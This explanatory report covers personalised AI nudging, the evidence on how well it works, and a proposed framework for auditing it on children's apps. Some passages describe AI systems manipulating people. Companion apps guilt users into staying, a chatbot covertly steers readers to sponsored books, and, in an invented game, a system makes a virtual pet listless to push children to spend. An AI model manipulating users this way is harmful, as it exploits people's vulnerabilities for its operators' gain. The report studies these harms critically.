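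One test for manipulation might be whose interests the influence serves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings mainly to serve the system's or designer's objectives rather than goals those people would endorse on reflection. For example, a rehabilitation robot might avoid difficult but necessary exercises because patients engage more with comfortable ones, even if its designers did not intend this.

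### Four questions about a feed and a game offer

Carroll and colleagues divide the problem into four parts, each of which is hard to measure.

- A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It may never learn to act on that incentive.
- It has intent, in their sense, if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. This doesn't imply consciousness. One proposed test is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects.
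- Its influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how it is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable, because the question may itself suggest the answer.
- Its influence is harmful if the person would have been better off without it. Deciding what counts as better off requires a value judgement.

Suppose a video feed that maximises viewing time over a month has learned that one user stays up later if the third video of the evening makes her angry. The influence is hidden and targets a weakness, but nobody intended it, so it is not manipulation under Susser and colleagues' account. That would arguably change if an employee discovered the pattern and the company chose to keep it. A definition that requires intent can therefore give companies a reason not to investigate.

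The feed clearly has an incentive and its influence is covert, which answers two of Carroll and colleagues' questions. Engineers could test for intent by checking whether the feed stops showing angry videos when they no longer keep the user watching. Whether the feed harms her depends partly on how much she values the videos and how much sleep she loses. Real feeds may have learned something similar. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, but acknowledge that supply and demand may also explain why such posts spread.

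Suppose the puzzle game sells extra lives at a fixed price with a ten-minute countdown. Designers wrote the offer, but the system learned to show it after a narrow defeat to players who tend to buy when frustrated. Susser and colleagues' definition requires influence to be both intended and hidden. The offer may not meet it, even though the countdown and the timing work together, because players can see the countdown and nobody chose the hidden timing. If the countdown is false and the same offer returns the next day, the designers are deceiving players, whatever the system has learned.

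The system receives a reward for each sale, so the offer gives it an incentive to exploit players' frustration. The offer is partly covert, because players see the countdown but not the reason for the timing. Harm is somewhat easier to investigate here than with the feed, because the company could ask buyers a week later whether they regretted the purchase, or check whether they exceeded a spending limit they had set themselves.

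The incentive to manipulate can also lie outside the algorithm. A feed may optimise only for the next click, but if engineers repeatedly retrain it and keep whichever version earns the most revenue over several months, they may be selecting for long-term manipulation without knowing it. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. People trying to prevent manipulation can therefore start with what a company rewards and leave the question of intent to those who assign blame.

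### The case for personalised nudges

Carroll and colleagues warn against treating all influence as manipulation. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises is useless unless it changes what students know, and a student can meaningfully ask for that influence. Sunstein argues for tailoring nudges to individuals because a nudge that helps most people can harm others whose circumstances differ, which he calls the problem of heterogeneity. Mills cites an experiment in which a message meant to encourage saving had the opposite effect on a minority, who took it as permission to spend more now.

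Suppose a higher default contribution to a pension leaves 700 workers £100 better off each, but costs 300 workers with expensive debts £150 each. The net gain is £70,000 − £45,000 = £25,000. If software could identify the 300 and leave their contributions alone, the gain would be £70,000. Personalisation also partly answers an old criticism of nudging, that a distant official cannot know what is best for people with different needs.

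Thaler and Tucker applied similar reasoning to information in 2013. As Mills and Sætra describe it, their "choice engine" would use data and algorithms to decide which details each person sees in documents such as contracts, so that everyone understood as much as possible. Mills and Sætra also describe a health-research system that predicts how well a technique will work for a given group. For example, it can estimate what share of care-home residents aged 68 to 79 would stop smoking for at least three months if they set themselves goals. No human expert could review all the relevant studies for every group.

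Yeung concedes that data-driven nudges can avoid the crudeness of a speed hump. But the argument for tailoring assumes that the system aims to benefit the user. With the same data, a pension provider that charges a percentage of savings would earn more by nudging all 1,000 workers. Most of the deployed systems described earlier maximise clicks, visits or sales, and differences in how people respond to a nudge do not necessarily reflect differences in what they need.

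### Yeung's objections and the replies

Yeung doubts that users' consent can make hypernudges legitimate. People rarely read privacy policies, and one study estimated that reading every policy they encounter would take 244 hours a year. A policy detailed enough to be accurate would overwhelm readers, and a short one would leave out what they need to know. Companies also find new uses for data after collecting it. In one experiment, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether other people's emotions affected what they posted. The company said users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung replies that users could not have expected such an experiment, and that Facebook had probably not thought of it either when it wrote the terms.

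This objection is even stronger for self-generated nudges. Facebook could have asked users for consent before the experiment began, but a company cannot ask users to consent to a specific influence it doesn't know about.

Yeung also argues that agreeing to share data is not agreeing to be deceived, which would require people to consent to the technique itself. She imagines a sign at a cafeteria entrance explaining that the manager has put healthy food in prominent places so that customers are more likely to choose it. Such a sign might make the nudge acceptable, but Yeung expects it would also make the nudge less effective.

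Mills reports that several experiments have found that nudges still work when people know about them. If so, a company loses little by disclosing its nudges, and a nudge that works only in secret deserves suspicion. But Mills knew of no study that had tested this on hypernudges. A company whose system generates its own nudges would also struggle to disclose them fully. It could disclose the system's objective and the features the system can vary, but not which combination it uses on a particular person or why that combination works.

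Another reply is to let users control how a feed ranks posts, for example by making recency count for 25 per cent of a post's score and likes for 50 per cent. Mills doubts that this would make a feed understandable, because somebody still has to define recency, and other people's likes would still affect what each user sees. A feed that uses 100 variables might let users adjust only five, and the company would choose which five.

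Users could instead say what they want from the system without having to understand it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask people how much time they would like to spend there next month, and consider the answer when ordering their feeds. It could also ask later whether they approved of how they had changed, although people might approve only because the system had changed them. Carroll and colleagues recognise that a platform may have a conflict of interest, since users who ask for less time would see fewer advertisements.

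Even genuine consent would not resolve all of Yeung's concerns. She argues that liberal political theory offers little basis for objecting to features that keep people logged in, provided companies disclose them and users agree. But people's surroundings, including technology, shape how they see themselves and the world. When a few companies shape those surroundings for millions of people, they affect democracy in ways that no single user can accept or refuse on behalf of the rest.

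## Measured effects and harms

How much these objections matter depends partly on how strongly nudges affect people. Trials of hundreds of ordinary, human-designed nudges give a baseline for judging what personalisation adds.

### How well ordinary nudges work

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants. It first reported an average effect of d = 0.45, and a later version gives 0.43. Here d is the difference between the averages of the nudged and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of results within a group. If results follow a bell curve, d = 0.43 puts the average nudged person ahead of about 67 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if nudging had no effect.

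Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Mertens and colleagues detected this publication bias but judged it moderate. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data and judged the bias severe. They used a set of models that estimate how likely different results are to be published, and gave most weight to the models that fitted best.

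| Kind of nudge | Average d before correction | Average d after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as simpler labels | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults and order | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |

Ranking a feed is a structural nudge, while most notifications resemble reminders. The corrected effect of structural nudges is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, so the paper's title overstates its result for this group. The analysis found strong evidence that the average effect of information nudges is zero. Szászi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also corrected the average to about zero, but they name defaults as an exception.

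Some nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), both corrected analyses imply large differences between nudges, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. If the average is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, about one nudge in six has an effect above 0.5, and the same share backfire as strongly. Yet 91 per cent of the estimates in the data are positive. The models account for this by assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically and that researchers left many negative results unpublished. The data would fit equally well if few nudges backfired, most did almost nothing and some worked very well. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects to averaging such different studies at all.

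These differences between studies matter for personalised nudging, because a system that tries many nudges and keeps the best can succeed even if the average nudge is useless. But each study had its own nudge, setting and participants, so the differences don't establish that different people respond best to different nudges. Unless people do differ in this way, a system gains nothing from a personal profile.

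DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing results by obtaining every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, which test nudges in government services. The 126 trials covered 23 million people, and the nudges raised the share who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which small studies made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

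Later reviews also found small average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other methods. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title after a similar correction.

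An ordinary nudge probably changes what one or two people in a hundred do, though defaults can have a much larger effect. Companies with personalised systems often report gains that look even smaller, such as the 0.28 per cent rise in days of use at Douyin. But they usually compare a new personalised system with an older one, so these figures measure only the latest improvement, not the whole effect of personalisation.

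### What personal data add to a message

People tailored messages long before language models existed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites a review of 57 studies in which printed health advice changed behaviour more when it suited the reader's background, habits and attitudes. It also cites research in which advertisements matched to the viewer's personality drew more clicks and purchases.

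Across four studies with 1,788 participants, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages written by ChatGPT had more influence when they matched a person's psychological profile than when they were general. Many such studies measure influence by asking people how persuasive they found a message or what they intend to do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which found only seven suitable studies, cautions that these measures differ in how close they come to actual behaviour.

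The best-known figure comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had 81.2 per cent higher odds of winning greater agreement when given personal data about participants than a human opponent without the data. In the study, 900 people held ten-minute debates with either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and rated their agreement before and after. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

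The 81.2 per cent increase in odds compares GPT-4 given personal data with a human, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with a machine. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites it as the gain from personalisation. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates that gain. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 per cent higher than a human's, so the data multiplied its odds by 1.812 / 1.219, or about 1.49.

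The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The plausible range for the gain runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, so the experiment is consistent both with personal data having no effect and with it doubling the odds.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test. Across three experiments, 19 language models tried to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation: putting the person's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations that included personal data, and using a reward model to pick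 the reply most likely to persuade that person. The table compares the average gain in persuasion from personalisation with gains from other changes.

| Change | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a reward model pick the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.32 |
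| Holding a conversation instead of showing a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

When instructed only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. Giving them personal data as well added about half a point, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

The two studies conflict much less than their headline findings suggest. Salvi and colleagues held only 150 debates in each of their four main conditions, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Hackenburg and colleagues' larger study is the better guide to effects on political opinions. An earlier paper, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had suggested that personalisation might matter more in conversation than in single messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations and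 still found only a small gain.

However, the comparison may miss some tailoring, because even a model without personal data could adapt its replies to what the participant had just written. The models could also have a large overall effect even if personal data added little to it. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is a harm of AI persuasion whether or not it is personalised.

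### Advice, donations and shopping

Personal data may matter more when people make their own decisions. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers chose stocks of similar merit and assigned the AI a ranking to argue for, so following its advice did not show better judgement. For half of the participants, the AI adapted its arguments to their background and values. For a separately chosen half, it adapted its tone to their personality.

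Tailored arguments raised the share of participants who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0 per cent (42 of 120) to 59.2 per cent (71 of 120). Tailored tone had no reliable effect on rankings. Participants noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable, so a company that monitored only satisfaction would have missed the arguments' effect.

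*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they donated.

The effect on stock rankings may have been larger partly because the participants had no settled opinion to defend, as many people do in politics. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also distinguishes framing a message with facts about the user's background from matching its content to what determines the user's behaviour. A person's age and values are directly relevant to how much investment risk to take, but may not help much to predict which political argument will convince them. The stock experiment was small, though, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from modest to very large.

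A wrong profile can make a message less effective. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people charity appeals and let them donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus. Human writers and a language model tailored some appeals to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each reader also saw deliberately mismatched appeals, written for a different kind of person. Personalisation made appeals more effective in one of the two studies, and false personalisation made them less effective in the other. The language model's appeals raised slightly more than the human ones in both studies.

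The effects of repeated use can also be mistaken for effects of personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, one had a profile from a survey, and one had no personal information. People's sense of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly because of repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Without the third version, the researchers might have attributed all the changes to personalisation. They designed the trial to detect effects of d = 0.30 or more, so it could have missed smaller ones.

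The largest effect in this group of trials came from one that used no personal profiles. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column gives the average share of the books each participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero.

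| How readers shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that argued for sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that argued for them but hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

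Random choice would have led about 20 per cent of readers to pick a sponsored book, so order alone had little effect and the chatbot's arguments had a large one. Labels reduced this effect, but the reduction could be due to chance. It is not clear that the persuasion harmed readers, since roughly a third of each group kept their book when offered a dollar instead, whether or not the chatbot had argued for sponsored books. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade.

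### What feeds do to time and opinions

Researchers can distinguish harm caused by a feed's personalisation from harm caused by the rest of the product by switching off only the personalised order. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, a study of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

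A newer experiment suggests that switching a personalised feed off may not reveal all of its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active users of X, formerly Twitter, to a personalised or a chronological feed for seven weeks. According to the summary in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), people who moved to the personalised feed became more engaged and their opinions shifted in a conservative direction, while people who moved to the chronological feed showed no comparable change. Neither group changed its hostility towards political opponents.

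The researchers traced part of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The personalised feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Those accounts stayed in their feeds after the personalised ranking was turned off. A trial that only removes personalised ranking can therefore miss effects the ranking has already had. The Facebook and Instagram study has this limitation, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that ranking never changes opinions.

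Feeds that maximise engagement don't necessarily show people what they want to see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the angry and hostile posts, but it could also have reinforced echo chambers, because users tended to want posts from their own side.

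In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new social media rankings on 9,386 adults for six months around the 2024 American election. Participants installed a browser extension that could change what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. One group kept the ordinary ranking, and each of the other groups got a different new one. One new ranking promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

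Together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth of about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a reduction of 2.1 degrees. The new rankings did not affect well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so the effects might be larger if a platform made the change itself.

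These trials mostly changed which posts the feed favoured, so they measure the effect of the feed's objective more than that of personal data. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on both together. As the title indicates, the combination made audiences more polarised and led them to more extreme content.

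A nudge meant to reduce use can increase it if the recommender learns from people's responses. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that ran for about a week in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10 per cent of users, the app raised the clips' ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign.

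Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender having shown some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The reminders provided that evidence, and the system then recommended more celebrity entertainment, which was more effective at keeping people watching.

The typical user spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, so a 2.18 per cent rise is a little over two minutes a day. But only 18.5 per cent of the chosen group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the other users. If the campaign affected only the users who received a reminder because of it, their use rose by roughly a quarter of an hour a day. The researchers see the change partly as a better match between people and videos. They measured app use but not sleep, so it is unclear whether users were worse off.

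### Time that people would rather not spend

Extra time on an app is a harm only if people would rather have spent it on something else. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated how often this happens in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to cut down for three weeks. This group continued to use their phones less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Other participants got an app that let them set their own daily limits. Someone with perfect self-control would not need it, but this group cut its use of social media and similar apps by about 16 per cent.

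The economists fitted a model of habit and self-control to these results and attributed 31 per cent of social media use to self-control problems. By that estimate, someone who spends 100 minutes a day on these apps would spend 69 if they could keep to their own plans. The figure depends on the model. It also covers everything that draws people to their phones, including messages from friends, so it can't be used to work out how many of the 31 minutes are due to personalised ranking.

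Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, can discourage people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly four in ten, the companion replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

The researchers then tested these replies on 3,300 American adults. The most effective replies increased engagement after the goodbye by more than ten times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to abandon the app. People normally write little after saying goodbye, so even this increase may amount to only a few more messages. The study did not examine how companies trained the models, so it cannot show whether designers asked for these tactics or the models learned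 them. The results are evidence about the product rather than about personalisation, since a plea to stay can work without any personal data.

### Children and teenagers

Children are probably easier to influence than adults. Young children often don't recognise that an advertisement is trying to persuade them. In the early teens, young people become more sensitive to rewards and to their peers' opinions, while their self-control continues to develop into adulthood. A system that directs nudges at the people who respond most could therefore concentrate on children even without a record of their age. The chatbot that learned in training to identify exploitable users needed only a clue that distinguished them from other users.

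*Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* (Radesky and colleagues, 2022) examined apps used by three- to five-year-olds. About four-fifths of the apps had manipulative features, such as a character who urges the child to keep playing, a countdown or a lure to watch an advertisement. The study didn't measure how much longer children played because of these features.

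A few experiments show that particular features influence teenagers. In *The Power of the Like in Adolescence*, Sherman and colleagues (2016) showed 32 teenagers photographs in a laboratory version of Instagram and set the number of "likes" shown on each. The teenagers were more likely to approve of a photograph that seemed popular, even if it showed smoking or drinking. This is causal evidence that the number of likes shown changes what teenagers do. But the sample was small, the decision was trivial, and everyone could have seen the same number, so the experiment is not evidence about personalisation.

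Most of the evidence on technology and teenagers' mental health is correlational. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. This average could hide larger effects on some children. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), Orben and colleagues found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at certain ages, around 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Although the heavier use came first, it may not have caused the decline, because something else, such as trouble at school, might lead to both.

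The strongest causal evidence of harm concerns college students. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) could compare colleges that had it with colleges that didn't yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. But Facebook introduced its News Feed only in 2006, towards the end of this expansion, so the harm came largely from a product without a personalised feed. The results suggest that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

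No comparable trial has isolated the effect of personalised ranking on children. Hackenburg et al. and Stray et al. recruited only adults, and it would be unethical to assign children to a system to find out whether it harms them. Researchers could ethically give some children a less personalised feed, with their parents' consent. Until they do, the case for protecting children from personalised nudges rests mainly on what is known about child development and on effects measured in adults.

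### Which harms have the strongest evidence

The table ranks five possible harms by how well the evidence supports them. A high place doesn't mean that a harm is more serious.

| Harm | Quality of the evidence | Role of personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | Strong: randomised trials on live platforms, and people's own choice of limits | Personalised feeds increase use, but nobody has measured how much of the extra time people regret |
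| Changed views | Good: large randomised trials, mostly with small effects | A personalised feed shifted opinions on X, but personal data add little to political messages |
| Lost money | Moderate: trials show changed choices and spending, but seldom measure loss or regret | Tailored arguments changed stock rankings, but a chatbot redirected book choices without a profile |
| Distress | Mixed: causal evidence for early Facebook, no effect on well-being from changed rankings | Little direct evidence |
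| Loss of autonomy | Weak: only indirect measures | Unknown |

The trials with e-books and puzzle games leave little doubt that software can change what people buy, and money could rank higher if that were the only question. But the trials are weaker evidence of harm. Most of the readers who had turned down the dollar to keep their book did so again after learning of the sponsorship, and the puzzle-game experiment did not measure regret. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of Americans who had followed financial advice from AI said that it had hurt their finances. The survey can't distinguish bad advice from bad luck, or personalised advice from general advice.

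Researchers disagree about what to measure when they study autonomy. If autonomy requires people to know what is influencing them, the e-book experiment is worrying, since few readers noticed the persuasion. But disclosure may not protect anyone, since nudges tend to work even on people who know about them. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, susceptibility depends instead on whether the person already wanted the option. That is reassuring if nudges mostly help people do what they already had in mind. In the stock experiment, however, the participants who had disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards its ranking, even though they considered its advice less correct, perhaps partly because they had further to move.

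## What an audit would ask of a company

Researchers could measure these effects because they ran the trials and knew who had received what. An auditor, an outsider who checks a company against a list of criteria, starts with a finished product and whatever records the company kept. Ganapini and Panai drew up 94 questions for auditors in *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, which covers social media and video games.

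Ganapini and Panai consider a nudge neither good nor bad in itself, but think it becomes dangerous in combination with other conditions, such as users too young to resist it, a platform where strangers can contact children, or a company that is slow to notice when something goes wrong. Several small risks can add up to a large one, so only about a third of the questions concern the nudges themselves. The stated goal is "moral neutrality", which they leave broad enough to suit different ethical views and legal systems.

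### Four groups of questions

| Group | What it covers | Example | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The company's ethics committee, codes, staff training and legal compliance | Does the committee have a procedure for weighing a child's interests against shareholders'? | Public document |
| System | The software that delivers the nudges, and whoever handles problems | How many programs can act at the same time? | Logs, register or database |
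| User | Children's ages, abilities and vulnerabilities | Has the company checked how accurately it identifies users' ages? | Test of the product |
| Message | The nudges | Is there a catalogue of designed nudges? | Risk assessment and internal documents |

Ganapini and Panai specify the kind of proof needed for each of the 94 questions. For 64, it is a document, such as a procedure manual, an employee handbook, a contract with an outside expert or an ethical risk assessment. For 22, the auditor tests the product, and for seven, the auditor examines its code, design or functions. Only one question, about how many programs can act at once, is answered from logs, and none involves checking a log of the nudges that children saw.

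Documents are still useful. A company with no written definition of a nudge can hardly train its developers to spot one, and an auditor can hold a company to a signed statement. But a procedure manual proves only that a procedure exists, and Ganapini and Panai accept one as proof that a company can detect problems nobody predicted.

### A game with personalised offers

In an invented example, children aged 8 to 12 look after a virtual dog in a phone game. Staff wrote 60 offers for food, toys and blankets at fixed prices, and an AI system chooses which offer each child sees and when. The company later let the system control the dog's mood, the weather in the game and how quickly the dog comes when called, and added a language model that rewords each offer in the dog's voice to suit the child. The system's objective is spending over the next seven days.

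Suppose the system has learned that children who check on their virtual dog before school buy more if the dog has been listless for two evenings. It now makes the dog listless for those children, and nobody at the company knows it is doing this.

The auditor first asks for the catalogue of designed nudges, which an ethics committee should have approved. The company produces its 60 offers, all harmless. The listless dog is not among them, because nobody designed it as a nudge. The company could instead list what the system can vary. Five moods, four kinds of weather and three speeds of response give 60 combinations for one evening, which a committee could review, but seven evenings give 60⁷, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences.

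The next two questions are factual. The auditor must establish whether the system creates nudges on the fly for each child and whether it arranges their sequence, and can confirm from the code that it does both. These answers are useful because they show that the catalogue is incomplete. But they have no consequences for the company, because Ganapini and Panai set no pass mark and say they don't yet offer a way to rate companies or their levels of risk.

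The auditor then asks whether anyone has looked for unintentional nudges. Ganapini and Panai mean expected nudges that combine into an unexpected one, but they give no method for finding them. The company's staff have checked whether several offers in a row might put too much pressure on a child, and found no problem. They have also been trained to recognise nudges, but they see the dog's mood as part of the story rather than a nudge. The auditor receives a risk assessment that records a search with no findings, and can't tell from it whether there was nothing to find or the staff looked in the wrong place.

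Questions about anomalies might fill this gap. Ganapini and Panai want companies to monitor children separately from other users, examine subgroups and look for extreme behaviour. But an anomaly is a departure from what is normal, so if 40,000 children each buy one extra blanket, none of them stands out, and the higher spending soon becomes normal. They also acknowledge that personalised experiences are hard to compare, so a company may need to collect a lot of data before a problem shows. They ask the company's ethics committee to justify how long the company waits.

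Auditors would also ask whether experts approve generated messages before release. If 200,000 children play each day and see three offers each, the language model writes 600,000 messages a day. Reading them all at 20 seconds each would take about 3,300 hours, a full working day for more than 400 people. Ganapini and Panai suggest approval in advance only for "some interactive processes". The company could make approval feasible by having the model write 500 versions beforehand, which one person could read in three hours. The system would then choose among them, but the company could no longer send messages written for a single child.

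Ganapini and Panai also ask for checks after release, with experts continuously monitoring what children receive, even if only by sampling. Suppose one message in 1,000 is cruel or frightening. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random messages a day would find none on about 37 per cent of days, but would probably find one within a week. Sampling therefore works reasonably well for messages that are bad in themselves, but poorly for cases like the listless dog. "I've been cold since yesterday, and a blanket might help" seems innocent to a reviewer who doesn't know that the system chose the dog's mood to encourage the sale.

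Finally, the auditor asks whether the company tells users when the system is nudging them. Ganapini and Panai propose an on-screen sign, such as a red light, for this purpose. They also propose alerting children who behave in unexpected ways, and their parents, with advice suited to the child's age. In this game the system is always choosing something, so the light would always be on and children would learn to ignore it. The company also couldn't warn parents about the listless dog until it had discovered it.

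The list contains no direct question about what the system maximises, which is a more serious limitation. The closest question is whether the company has set performance indicators for its nudges. Another is whether nudges extend use beyond the company's own risk thresholds, but a company can satisfy that one by setting the thresholds high. An auditor who knew that the system was maximising children's spending would have a reason to examine everything it controls, including the dog.

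Ganapini and Panai write that their framework "has not proven its value on the ground" and needs testing. One could test it by building several known nudges into a trial version of a game, including some learned by the system, and counting how many an audit team finds. The invented game suggests that the team would do well at finding the written offers and poorly at finding the rest.

### Profiling children to protect them

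Some of the audit's questions require a company to learn more about children than it otherwise would. To judge whether its messages suit its users, it has to assess their age, command of the language and reading comprehension, and whether they belong to a protected category. Ganapini and Panai recommend doing most of this at registration. They also recommend that profiling be off by default unless the company has examined and justified it.

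They recognise the conflict, and ask for an ethics committee and strict control over who handles the data. They also warn that a company might infer a child's disability without the child's knowledge and adapt the product to it. If the dog game's maker knows that a child reads poorly, it can send simpler messages, but its system can also learn that poor readers buy without checking the price.

Keeping such facts out of the system that selects offers would help, but the system could still pick up the same difference from how long a child spends on each screen. A company can avoid part of the problem by protecting everyone. Spending limits, a pause button and plain language, all of which Ganapini and Panai recommend, work without a profile. Without profiles, though, the company could not see whether one group of children is faring worse than the others. It could study that with volunteers whose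 parents have agreed, instead of assessing every child who registers.

### The draft international standard

Part of Ganapini and Panai's work went to a European committee preparing a standard on the same subject, and Panai helped lead that project. A standard is an agreed set of requirements that companies can adopt voluntarily and that contracts or laws can refer to.

The original proposal, on the British standards body BSI's page *AI-enhanced Nudging*, argued that AI-enhanced nudges are so subtle and widespread that regulators struggle to enforce existing law on personal data and unfair commercial practices. The proposed methods would let companies assess themselves and third parties audit them. Companies would assess risks and set up warnings for users before release, then monitor the system afterwards.

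The proposal excluded nudges that people design and build into deterministic systems, which follow fixed rules, on the grounds that responsibility for them is direct. This would leave out much that harms users, such as a nine-screen cancellation procedure that is the same for everyone. It would also give companies a reason to describe their software as rule-based.

Genorma's *AI-enhanced nudging*, an entry in a catalogue of standards, records that an earlier European project was deleted in October 2022. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* lists a later vote on parallel development of the same text. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from the German standards body, dates the start of the present European project to December 2024. That project shares its text with the international project, ISO/IEC 25029, which ISO registered as a draft international standard in April 2026.

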